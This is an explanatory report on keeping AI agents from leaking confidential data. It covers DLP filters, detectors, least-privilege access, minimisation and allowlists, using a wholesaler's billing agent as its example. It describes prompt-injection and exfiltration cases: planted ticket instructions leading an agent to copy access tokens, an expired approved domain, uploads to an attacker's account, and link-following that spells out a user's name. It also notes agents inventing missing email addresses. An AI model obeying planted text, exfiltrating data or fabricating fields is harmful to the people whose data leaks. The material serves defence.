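The formula depends heavily on independence. Imagine that one agent in a hundred always obeys a certain text and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but sending the text 500 times to the same agent still has only a 1% chance of working. Real agents lie somewhere between this case and the formula, as the test results show:

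| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, FinVault | 7.4% | 8 | 46% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, FinVault | 6.7% | 8 | 43% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-Max, FinVault | 50.0% | 8 | 99.6% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, screen use | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

In every row, repeated attempts achieved less than the formula predicts, because some targets were easy to break and others hardly ever broke. Once an attacker has broken the easy ones, further attempts add little. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

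In FinVault, Claude Haiku resisted slightly more attack attempts than Claude Sonnet, but attackers compromised more of Haiku's vulnerabilities because its failures were spread more widely. A company comparing models should therefore look at the attack success rate after many attempts as well as the average rate.

Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that favour the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal will do better on the hundredth attempt than on the first, as Radware's researchers did when they refined their email to Deep Research until it worked every time. They could refine it on their own account, where the eventual victim would see none of the failures. An attacker who bought the same billing agent as the wholesaler could practise in the same way, and might then need to send the wholesaler only one email.

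Defenders can sometimes make repeated attempts harder. Five hundred messages from one sender ought to attract attention, and the wholesaler could block the address after the first few. This only helps if someone reads the messages, and a company that has handed its billing mailbox to an agent may have nobody doing that.

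## Scanning outgoing messages for sensitive data

A company can't count on an agent to resist every planted instruction or judge every record correctly, so it may also inspect the agent's messages before they are sent. Data loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data in use or in transit across a whole company, and blocks or flags anything that policy forbids from leaving. An output filter checks a single agent's text before anyone sees or receives it.

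Both use the same methods to recognise sensitive data. Most of these work best on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers. But the wholesaler mainly needs to keep customer A from seeing customer B's payment history and the credit-risk note, neither of which has a fixed format.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest method is to search for text that fits a pattern. Microsoft says its standard detectors search for keywords and regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters, such as four groups of four digits. Many filters also look for a confirming word near the match, such as "card".

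A checksum removes some of the accidental matches. Card numbers use the Luhn check:

1. Starting from the second digit from the right and moving left, double every other digit.
2. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, including those left unchanged.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which programmers use to test payment systems, passes the Luhn check. The check doubles every second digit, starting from the second-to-last, which here turns the 4 into an 8 and seven of the 1s into 2s, for a sum of 22. The other eight digits are all 1s, so the total is 30, and the number passes because 30 is a multiple of 10. If the last digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

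For any first fifteen digits, exactly one last digit makes the total a multiple of 10, so one in ten random sixteen-digit numbers passes the check. If the wholesaler used sixteen-digit order numbers and sent 2,000 invoices a month, about 200 of those invoices would contain an order number that passed. The filter could also check that the opening digits belong to a real card issuer, which would remove many, but not all, of these false matches.

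Whether a number counts as sensitive often depends on the surrounding words. Under the rules for labelling personally identifiable information (PII) in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026), the same test number counts as a card number if it is described as one, but not if it is described as an order number. A number presented as a card number counts even if it fails the checksum, because a company may still want to review it.

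Pattern matching works very well on some identifiers. Presidio, a free detector that Microsoft originally developed, found every American social security number in both test sets of *Mind the Gap* (2026), one of which contained unfamiliar kinds of text. But in *SurrogateShield* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, only 51% of Presidio's date-of-birth alarms were correct, because its rule matched dates of every kind. The issue, due and delivery dates on an invoice could therefore trigger false alarms.

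Bank details cause similar trouble. An eight-digit British account number looks like any other eight-digit number, including a date typed without spaces.

### Matching known records and documents

A company can avoid many accidental matches by searching for its own data instead of a general pattern. Microsoft calls this exact data match and lists fewer false alarms among its advantages. Microsoft's *Hash and upload the sensitive information source table* explains how the company first exports the values it wants to protect, such as customers' account numbers. A program then adds a value called a salt to each one and uses a hash function to turn the result into a code that is hard to reverse. The company uploads only the codes.

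When a message goes out, the filter picks out each string that could be an account number, hashes it the same way and looks for the code in the list. It can therefore recognise B's account number without storing it in readable form. The company still has to protect the list, because a thief who had both the codes and the salt could quickly try all 100 million possible eight-digit numbers.

Exact matching depends on distinctive values. B's balance of £7,000 is a poor choice for the list because the same figure will appear in many harmless messages. The list also needs regular updates, since it won't include customers who opened accounts after the last upload.

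A filter can use document fingerprints to recognise longer texts. One way to make a fingerprint is to divide a document into overlapping runs of five words and hash each run. The filter divides the outgoing message in the same way and counts how many of the document's runs it contains. A 100-word credit assessment has 96 such runs. If the agent copies the whole assessment, all 96 match. If it quotes one 12-word sentence, only eight match, or about 8%. Changing one word in the middle of that sentence reduces the matches to three.

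Fingerprints are therefore most useful for standard forms that an agent might send in full. Microsoft offers both exact and partial matching, but its fingerprints require a template of at least 256 characters, so a two-line credit-risk note may be too short.

### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label is a tag, such as "Confidential", on a file or an email. A DLP rule can act on the label without analysing the text, so labelling the credit-risk note can protect it even though it has no recognisable format.

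The protection may end when the agent writes something new. According to Microsoft, new content from agents in Agent 365, its system for managing agents, doesn't inherit labels from the source material, so an email quoting the confidential note would have no label. However, Microsoft states that new Word and PowerPoint content from agents built with Copilot Studio inherits the highest-ranking label among its sources.

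Label inheritance can block too much. The wholesaler's agent reads the confidential note to find A's payment terms. If it then wrote the cover letter in Word, the letter would inherit the note's label, and a DLP rule might stop it even if it mentioned only the terms. A more precise method would track, inside the agent, who may see each fact rather than who may see each file.

### Trained detectors

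A trained detector learns from examples to mark personal data in text. A recent one is OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which companies can download and run on a laptop. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model reads the whole text and estimates the probability of each of 33 tags for every token. One tag means "nothing sensitive". Each of eight categories of sensitive data has four other tags, which mark whether a token begins, continues, ends or forms the whole of an item. A second step chooses the most likely valid sequence of tags, which rules out, for example, an account number that ends before it begins.

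The eight categories are names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, account numbers, web addresses, dates and secrets such as passwords. A finance team's opinion of a customer doesn't belong to any of them.

A detector's recall is the share of sensitive items it finds, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are right. De Bourcy and colleagues measured 98% recall and 94% precision for OpenAI's detector on a large benchmark of invented text. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the same model on English financial documents and found 49% recall and 64% precision. Part of the gap arises because Uppala required the detector to find the exact start and end of each item, while de Bourcy and colleagues counted individual tokens. Even so, a company that relied on OpenAI's figures would probably be disappointed with the results on its financial documents.

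Uppala also compared several detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. On the same financial documents, Presidio scored 0.39, Privacy Filter 0.55 and GPT-4o 0.58. An older, smaller language model scored 0.68 after training on 500 labelled examples of such documents, though Uppala appears to have scored it more leniently by counting partial overlaps as correct. Training on a company's own documents is likely to help more than switching to a larger general detector.

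Detectors also depend on the text near a number. Privacy Filter found 92% of phone numbers that came just after a short description, but only 32% of those that stood alone. It found 100% of account numbers with a description and 80% without one. In further tests, recall fell as the distance between a number and the text explaining it grew. This could matter for invoices and reports, where a number's only description may be a heading at the top of a column.

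Hsu and Berlin, who work on AI security at Cisco, compared detectors. They first adjusted each detector so that, in any one category of sensitive data, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. They then measured how much of the sensitive data each detector found in invented text in eight languages. Their own detector found 97.6% of card numbers, while one from NVIDIA found 68.5%.

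These figures depend on who labelled the test data. Hsu and Berlin had relabelled the text using the same rules they used to train their detector. With the benchmark's original labels, the detector's recall was still 95.5% for card numbers but fell from 85.4% to 39.4% for tax numbers. The original labels included many numbers with nothing nearby to show what they were, so the drop may be due as much to the labels as to the detector.

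How much a scan catches depends at least as much on the type of data as on the choice of detector. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 invented records in 25 languages. For the most sensitive items, such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, the share found ranged from 7% for Presidio to 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions, such as a surname with an initial, and Claude found 84%.

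The large language model tested in *Mind the Gap* found 78% of people's names in unfamiliar text, while spaCy, a much simpler program, found 95%. A company can reasonably use pattern matching for identifiers with a fixed format and a trained model for the rest.

### A language model as judge

All the methods so far look for sensitive items, but a language model can also judge whether a message suits its recipient. *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026) includes instructions for using a model this way, in what comes close to a test of contextual integrity. The model reads the agent's history and latest message, identifies what the message shares or implies, considers the relationship between sender and recipient, and then blocks or allows the message.

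*AgentRaft* (2026) has several models vote on whether an agent sent more data than the user intended and the task required. In one of its examples, an agent needs to email part of a customer's record but passes the whole record to the email tool, including the card number and security code.

Using a separate judge to check outgoing messages makes sense because agents often leak data they recognise as sensitive. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) cites earlier research in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

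Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested a judge themselves, on the narrower question of whether a text disclosed a protected fact. It caught 39 of 40 disclosures and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless texts. These results are encouraging, but 20 texts are far too few to establish the false-alarm rate, which could still be as high as 14%.

If the judge reads the agent's full history, it may follow instructions that a stranger has planted there. Showing it only the outgoing message reduces that risk, but it might then mistake "other local shops settle within ten days" for general knowledge about the trade. The judge also needs the wholesaler's rules. Without them, it may approve a message that tells A why its payment terms have changed, because the explanation seems helpful.

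### The wholesaler's records

The table shows how each method would probably handle three messages to customer A.

| Method | Email containing B's payment history | Email quoting the credit-risk note on A | A's correct invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and checksums | Finds a bank or card number, but not late payments | Finds nothing | May flag bank details and order numbers |
| Exact matching | Finds B's account number if it is on the list | Finds nothing, or only A's own details | May flag A's own details |
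| Document fingerprints | Finds a complete copy of a standard report | Finds a complete copy of a long note, but not one sentence | Passes |
| Sensitivity labels | Blocks the labelled file, but not text copied from it | Blocks the labelled file, but not text copied from it | Passes unless it inherits a label |
| Trained detector | Finds names and account numbers, but not late payments | Finds nothing, or only a name | Flags names, addresses and bank details |
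| Language model as judge | Can recognise that the history belongs to B | Can recognise the finance team's opinion | Usually passes |

If the agent rewords the information instead of copying it, as in the summaries described earlier, only the judge has a good chance of detecting the leak.

Invoices are hard to filter because they rightly contain names, addresses and bank details. A filter that blocks personal and financial data will block correct invoices, while one that ignores these items will let one customer's details reach another. The filter has to determine whose data the message contains and who will receive it.

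Ogundoyin and Ikram measured the cost of ignoring this distinction. They ran groups of AI agents that passed information to one another, with rules about which agent could receive which facts. They then compared three filters on 405 scenarios:

| Filter | Forbidden disclosures that still got through | Permitted disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, removing what it finds | 35.5% | 34.7% |
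| Removal of everything that a stronger detector finds | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| The stronger detector, with a check on permissions | 29.3% | 94.1% |

Checking permissions preserved far more legitimate information while stopping almost as many leaks. However, the scenarios contained 34,581 forbidden disclosures and only 303 permitted ones, all from ten scenarios. A much higher proportion of an invoicing agent's disclosures would be permitted. The paper also reports that no permitted disclosures got through even without a filter, which is hard to explain, so the second column should be read with some caution.

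A simpler version, which used a fixed list of permitted facts and ignored the recipient, still provided most of the benefit. It let through every permitted disclosure and 29.8% of the forbidden ones. Checking the recipient should matter more at the wholesaler, where B's balance may appear in a letter to B but not in one to A.

The detector was the main weakness. Of the leaks that got past the filter with permission checks, 95.5% involved facts the detector had never flagged. It did worst with information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as the credit-risk note and other internal notes, and 55.7% of the forbidden disclosures of this kind got through.

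For invoices, the wholesaler could reverse exact matching. The filter would check that every account number, address and amount came from either A's record or the wholesaler's published details, instead of searching the message for forbidden values. B's account number would fail this check, and so would B's balance unless A's record contained the same figure. The credit-risk note would still get through, because it contains no such values and is about A anyway.

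### False alarms

Few messages contain leaks, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company sends 100,000 messages, 100 of which contain a leak. A filter that catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag 95 leaks and 999 harmless messages.

- Real alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False alarms: 99,900 × 0.01 = 999
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

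At three minutes per alarm, checking all 1,094 would take about 55 hours. The filter would also miss five leaks.

Catching more leaks barely raises the proportion of alarms that are real. With perfect recall, it would still be about 9% (100 of 1,099). Cutting false alarms to 0.1% of harmless messages would raise it to about 49%. This is why Hsu and Berlin fixed the false-alarm rate before they compared recall. Their 0.1% limit applied to each category separately, so a filter that looked for all twelve could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

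For the same reason, a detector's precision is higher on benchmarks than it would be in a real mailbox. Test documents usually contain more sensitive data than ordinary mail, so a larger share of the detector's alerts are correct.

A small company gets the same proportion of false alarms but has far fewer to check. If the wholesaler sent 500 messages a month, the filter would raise about five false alarms a month and one real alarm every two months. Somebody could check a month's alarms in 15 minutes. Invoices might sharply increase the number of false alarms, because they contain so many numbers and dates. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found a similar problem in maths lessons, where Presidio often mistook mathematical notation for personal data. Language models that took account of the mathematical context raised up to 90% fewer false alarms and found about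 as much of the real personal data.

A company also has to choose what happens after an alarm. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company that sets a separate policy for each use of AI. Depending on the policy, its filter blocks the request, masks the sensitive parts or replaces each value with a realistic substitute. The filter checks text on its way to an outside AI provider and restores the original values when the answer comes back. On an outgoing invoice, substitutes would be dangerous because A might send money to an account number that the filter had made up. If the number were masked, A couldn't pay at all. Holding an invoice until someone has checked it is usually the sensible choice.

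### Where the filter sits

A filter can check only the data that passes through it. Many companies put theirs at the mail gateway, the server that handles their ordinary email, where it can inspect the finished message, its attachments and every recipient, including blind copies. But emails sent by invoicing services such as PayPal bypass the gateway, and those sent through a delivery service such as Postmark may too. Web searches and posts in work chat also don't pass through it, and the filter can't tell who has access to a linked file.

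A filter on tool calls, placed between the agent and its connectors, can inspect an invoice note, a chat post or a web search before it is sent. It can't detect anything the tool adds afterwards, such as the blind copies made by the fake Postmark package. If the call contains only a file name, the filter also has to open the file to check its contents.

Detectors may also perform worse on tool calls. Before tuning, Ogundoyin and Ikram's detector found 85% of fixed-format identifiers in messages between agents, but only 39% in tool calls. Tool calls put values in separate fields, often without the surrounding words that help a detector recognise them.

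A third option is to check the model's final answer to its user. This can keep a confidential figure out of a chat window, or out of the address of an image there, if the filter acts before the browser displays anything. In the SearchLeak attack, Microsoft's protection acted too late. A filter on the final answer also misses whatever the agent sent earlier through its tools. In AgentLeak, a study cited by Ogundoyin and Ikram, checking only the final output missed 41.7% of violations.

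The payments company's filter can miss a different kind of leak. It inspects text on the way to the AI provider, so it can keep card numbers from reaching the model. But a model that has legitimately received B's history could still put it in an email to A.

An attacker may get the model to disguise the data before it reaches the filter, wherever the filter sits, as Radware's researchers did in their attack on Deep Research. Data that an agent over-shares by accident is normally undisguised, so content filters work better against accidents than against determined attackers.

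### Products for agents

Microsoft Purview, which classifies and protects data, now covers some agents. According to Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365, each new agent automatically gets activity logs and detection of sensitive data. But data loss prevention (DLP) rules don't apply until an administrator adds the agent to a policy, either by name or as part of a group. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* calls an agent's interactions "ungoverned" if nobody has done this. A wholesaler that already has DLP rules for its clerks could easily assume that they also cover its new billing agent.

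Once an agent is included in a policy, Purview can block or record its exchanges with people by email, in Teams, or through files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Purview also logs the agent's tool calls, but these aren't listed among the activities DLP covers. If the wholesaler's agent created A's invoice through a connector to the wholesaler's accounting software, Purview might therefore log the call without checking the invoice's text.

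Microsoft also warns that the agent doesn't detect when a rule has blocked its message, so the agent's owner has to monitor the policy. Otherwise, the agent might record A's invoice as sent when A never received it, and the wholesaler might chase A for a late payment.

The protection varies by type of agent. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists full information protection for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents and partial protection for those built with Copilot Studio. For Security Copilot agents, it lists only data classification, which identifies sensitive data but doesn't block it. Microsoft (2025) announced that DLP for prompts typed into Microsoft 365 Copilot would enter preview in November 2025 and begin general release in late March 2026. If a prompt contains a type of sensitive data that the DLP policy covers, the policy can stop Copilot from answering.

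Cisco, which competes with Microsoft in this market, has concentrated on making detection efficient enough to check everything. Hsu and Berlin designed their detector as a first stage that scans all traffic, so that slower and more computationally demanding checks need to examine only what it flags. It processed text two to ten times as fast as the three rival detectors they tested and used at least 94% less graphics memory. It reports every identifier it detects in its twelve categories, and the company's other software must then filter out the ones that don't matter.

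That division of labour would suit the wholesaler, because its own software has the customer list needed to tell A's account number from B's. But the detector detects only structured identifiers, such as bank account, passport and phone numbers. It would not pass the credit-risk note on for further checking unless the message also contained one of these.

### The Copilot labelling fault

In early 2026, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat made it ignore rules that should have kept it away from confidential emails. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) quotes Microsoft's customer notice CW1226324, dated 3 February. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders "even though confidential labels are set in place". Other folders did not seem to be affected.

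The site also shows how the rule should work. Its author sent an email about an invented "Project Bunny", labelled it Confidential, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. By then, Microsoft had fixed the fault in the author's system.

It is unclear how long the fault lasted. Office 365 for IT Pros reports that customers first complained on 21 January. According to The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft listed the problem as ongoing since that date, which might refer to either the first complaints or a faulty update. Microsoft began to deploy a fix within three hours of logging the problem on 3 February. It was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February and later announced that the fix had reached business customers worldwide.

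Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, because Copilot had used only emails that the user had written. If so, the fault didn't cause a leak by itself, but it removed a barrier that could have prevented one. Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager emails the sales manager about A's cash problems, labels the message Confidential and later asks Copilot to help with a reply to A. The rule normally stops Copilot from using the earlier email, but during the fault Copilot could have included information from it in the draft, and the finance manager would have had to notice and remove it before sending the reply.

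The affected companies had set up their labels and rules correctly, but Microsoft's code was at fault. They could have discovered the failure with the Project Bunny test, by putting a labelled email about an invented project in each mail folder and regularly asking Copilot about it.

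## Limiting what agents can read, write and contact

Before an agent starts work, a company can block it from opening certain records, writing certain text or contacting certain addresses. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even when planted text misleads the model. The company can also filter the agent's messages, but the filter has to recognise confidential information that the agent has already included.

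Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this principle to agents at several levels, including which tools an agent can see, when it can use them, what it can put in a tool's arguments, how much data the tool returns and how much authority one agent can hand to another. The wholesaler's agent needs only a few tools, but it can still leak records if its search tool returns every customer and its email tool accepts any address.

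### Access to records

B's payment history can't end up in A's email if the agent never reads it. When the clerk asks for A's invoice, the wholesaler's software could give the agent a temporary credential that opens only A's records and expires when the job ends. The same broad search for overdue invoices would then return only A's.

Many databases can enforce this through row-level security, rules that the database applies to each row of a table. At the wholesaler, a session opened for A could read only rows with A's customer number. The software that starts the job has to set that number, because a model that could set it might change it to B's. Row-level rules don't hide the credit-risk note, because it is part of A's own record. The wholesaler would have to move the note to a table the agent can't read, or deny the agent access to the column that holds it.

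In 2025, the security company General Analysis showed that an agent can leak private data when its credential ignores such rules. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) describes the company's test of the connector for Supabase, a database provider. In the test, a customer plants instructions in a support ticket, and a developer asks a coding agent to list the latest tickets. The agent follows the planted instructions and copies a private table of access tokens into the ticket, where the customer can read them.

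Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* compares the permissions of everyone involved in the attack. The customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. A human support worker could read and answer tickets but not open sensitive tables. The agent's credential, service_role, let it run any command on any table. The developer had asked only for a list of tickets, so the agent needed no more than the support worker's permissions, and with those the attack would have failed.

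Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) denies that the connector bypasses row-level security, but concedes that it may run with higher privileges, as it did in this test. The practical result is the same, because row-level security doesn't restrict the credential the connector used here. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through the connector.

Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had tried using classifiers. These measures reduced the risk but didn't eliminate it. The connector's read-only mode would have stopped this attack, because the agent couldn't have written to the ticket. But if the agent had also had an email tool, it could still have sent the tokens out. Supabase advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data, the live records of a business. That isn't possible for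 a billing agent, which needs A's real balance, so giving it a narrow credential is even more important.

Narrow access makes an agent less flexible. An agent that can read only A's records can't list every overdue account, so the wholesaler would need a separate agent for that report, preferably one that can't email customers. It also isn't always clear which permission is the narrowest. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their services. For about 30 to 33% of the Microsoft tasks and 3.2% of the Google ones, no single permission was the narrowest that would suffice. The alternatives always allowed different operations, so an administrator would have to choose which unneeded ability to grant.

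Some research systems choose permissions automatically. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) lists several, including MiniScope, which limits an agent's authority to its task, and AgenTRIM, which restricts the tools available at each step. If a system works out permissions from a written request, a manipulated request may ask for too much. The wholesaler sends the same kind of invoice every month, so it could write the permissions by hand.

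### Passing on only the necessary fields

Data minimisation means using only the data that a task needs. Before the agent starts, a separate program could read A's full record and pass the agent only the line items, the overdue balance, the 14-day terms and the bookkeeper's name. The agent could then announce the new terms but couldn't quote the finance team's reasons for them.

Ordinary code can do this when each fact has its own field. If the payment terms appear only inside the credit-risk note, something has to read the note and extract them. *Minim* (2026) describes a program that scores each element of a web page by how sensitive it is and how necessary it is to the task before an agent sees the page. The note would score high on both, which is another reason to store the terms separately.

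*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), an early system, used one language model to limit the data another could see. The first model received the user's task and all the user's data, and selected what was appropriate to share. The second model saw only that selection and talked to the outsider. The first model finished before the conversation began, so the outsider couldn't influence it.

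Bagdasarian and colleagues tested the design on invented people and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. When an outsider made up a situation that seemed to justify disclosure, an ordinary agent running Gemini Ultra protected only 45% of the private details. Adding the separate selection step raised this to 97%. However, even without an attack, the step lowered the share of appropriate questions answered correctly from 99% to 89%, because the first model sometimes withheld details the second needed.

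The benefit is less clear when nobody is attacking. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on 246 tasks that came with chats, emails or notes containing irrelevant private details. With this material filtered beforehand, GPT-4o leaked nothing in 84% of tasks, up from 65%, but completed 39%, down from 43.5%. With a detailed privacy instruction and worked examples instead, it leaked nothing in 92% of tasks and completed 40%. However, an instruction gives little protection against planted text, which cannot make an agent leak a record it never received.

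The models in both studies are old. *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) found that more capable models can do their tasks with less private information, which suggests that limiting this information may reduce usefulness less as models improve. But the models had trouble predicting how little information would be enough.

Minimisation also fails if the agent can fetch the data that was left out. *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a summary of what they needed to fill in a web form, but left fuller records within reach. The form required one detail that the summary lacked and suggested that extra information would help. Agents often searched the fuller records and submitted other private details they found there. The wholesaler might have this problem if A required suppliers to submit invoices through its own website and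 the form asked why the payment terms had changed.

Cheong and colleagues told the agents which sources and fields they could use. Under the strictest instructions, agents completed only 30% of tasks, and in 23% of runs they completed the task without an improper disclosure. Some entered "N/A" in required fields. In the job application test, even without these instructions, three models made up the missing email address every time. A billing agent that couldn't find A's payment terms might also invent some, so its software should stop the job if a required field is empty.

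A final check worked much better. Just before submission, another model cleared any optional field containing information that wasn't in the summary. The score for improper disclosure of the user's own data fell from 32.4% to 1.2%, and the score for other people's data fell from 43.9% to 1.4%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. But the check didn't clear required fields, and GPT-5.4 sometimes put private details in those. The body of an email is a required field, so this check wouldn't remove private details from A's cover email.

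### Templates, closed lists and drafts

The wholesaler could have ordinary code write the invoice instead of the model. The agent would supply only a customer number and a month, and the code would copy the descriptions, quantities and prices from the ledger into a template.

A cover email can use the same method. Code fills in the total, the due date and the overdue balance, and the agent chooses from a closed list of approved sentences, such as "Your payment terms are now 14 days." A choice among eight sentences carries at most three bits of information, far less than a free-text field can. But the agent can't explain an unusual delivery or apologise properly for a broken crate, so a clerk would have to write those messages.

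Results from AgentDAM support using short, fixed fields. At least one model leaked private details in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the length of the text may not explain the whole gap.

If a company wants to keep free text in tool calls, software can rewrite each call before it is sent. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) found that three older models included unnecessary private data in 81 to 88% of their tool calls, and in 36 to 76% even when told to protect privacy. Their program removes such data or makes it less specific. For example, if an agent asks a weather service for the weather at a cancer hospital's address, the program replaces the address with "New York, NY".

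Li and Xu scored the privacy cost of a tool call by adding up S × E × N for each private item the program detected:

- S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4.
- E is the exposure, from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement.
- N is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does.

The hospital's name, street and postcode scored 4, 3 and 3, for a total of 10, and the rewritten request scored zero. Across 307 tool calls, the program cut the average score by 81 to 92%, depending on the model. These figures exclude anything the program failed to detect, and its basic version found only 44% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers.

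The basic version also removed nothing from emails because it treated the whole body as necessary. It didn't penalize even an irrelevant mention of a lost job. When Li and Xu had GPT-4o judge each detected item separately, the program removed all the unnecessary items it had found in the 14 test emails, but this added about 0.8 seconds per tool call. Rewriting can also break a task. In a separate test of the basic version, four of 20 tasks failed because the program had removed addresses that a map service needed.

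Another option is to let the agent write emails freely but not send them. It could save A's email as a draft for the clerk to send. This prevents an immediate leak through the email, but does little more if the clerk sends drafts without reading them. Gmail's "compose" permission covers both drafting and sending, so the wholesaler would need a connector that offers the agent only the drafting tool.

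### Recipients taken from the customer record

An email tool could accept a customer number from the model instead of an address, and look up the billing contact itself. A stranger who asked for B's payment history would then receive nothing, even if the agent obeyed. This would also prevent wrongly guessed addresses, such as those on the onboarding emails in the Singapore and Korea tests.

The software should use the same customer number to open the records and to find the recipient. Otherwise, the agent could read customer B's record and send the contents to customer A, whose address is valid. The agent also mustn't be able to edit contact details, or planted text could get it to replace A's address with a stranger's before it sends the invoice.

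This limit causes some inconvenience. If A's new accountant asks for a copy of an invoice, the agent can't send one until a staff member has checked the request and added the accountant to A's record.

### Lists of permitted web addresses

An agent that can open web pages or display images also needs limits on which addresses it can contact. Salesforce had a list of approved domains before the ForcedLeak attack, but one of the domains had expired. Researchers registered it and used it to receive the leaked data. Willison reports that Salesforce corrected the list and introduced Trusted URLs, which stops its agents from creating links to untrusted domains.

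Approving a whole domain can still allow too much, as Superhuman found when an attack used Google Forms. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own servers. In a demonstration, planted text gave the agent the key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files there. The default list of approved sites in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a riskier site, which lets anyone record the web requests sent to it. A safe list should exclude any site where an outsider can collect data.

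Anthropic's web-fetch tool allowed Claude to open an exact web address only if the user had typed it or a search had returned it, not if Claude had composed it. This stopped attackers from using planted text to make Claude open one of their addresses with a confidential figure added to the end.

In July 2026, Willison described a loophole that Ayush Paul had found in Claude's web-fetching tool. The tool could follow links on pages it had already opened, so an attacker's website could offer a link for each letter of the alphabet and ask Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Each address was already on the page, but each choice among the 26 links revealed a letter, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic closed the loophole by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches, which also makes it less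 useful for research.

Developers can weaken the rule by accident. The tool accepted any link in a user message when Anthropic released it to developers in 2025. If the wholesaler's software pasted customers' emails into that message, the tool would treat every link in those emails as supplied by the user.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a broader set of restrictions for ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode. It announced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only saved copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads are unavailable, and answers may not include images. OpenAI says most users don't need these restrictions.

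Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes the mode because its limits don't depend on an AI model that an attacker could mislead. He adds that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Lockdown Mode doesn't stop planted text from reaching ChatGPT or making its answers wrong. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also leaves memory and file uploads unchanged and doesn't restrict network access in Codex, the company's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off connected apps. Administrators have to decide which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI warns that data could still leak through them.

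It advises those administrators to avoid actions that change or send something unless they are sure a malicious person couldn't see the result. An email to a customer fails that test if the customer might be the attacker. The wholesaler could use Lockdown Mode to analyze its accounts internally, but an agent that followed this advice strictly couldn't send invoices.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

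Willison argues that the only reliable defence against the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out is to remove one of the three. The way to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrustworthy input, using private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta's third ability is broader than Willison's because it includes actions such as deleting a record.

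The wholesaler's agent needs all three to answer customers. It reads their emails, looks up their accounts and replies. Removing any one of them leaves a different job:

| What the wholesaler removes | What the agent can still do | What staff must do |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Send monthly invoices from the ledger | Read and answer customers' emails |
| Private data | Answer questions about opening hours and delivery days | Answer any question about an account |
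| The way out | Read emails, look up accounts and draft replies | Send every reply |

Even in the first version, the software would also have to withhold order comments from the agent, because customers may have written them.

Meta's example of an email agent suggests the less drastic option of letting the agent write only to trusted recipients. But A is both the recipient and a possible source of planted text. If A's email got the agent to look up B, sending B's information to A's usual address would still be a leak.

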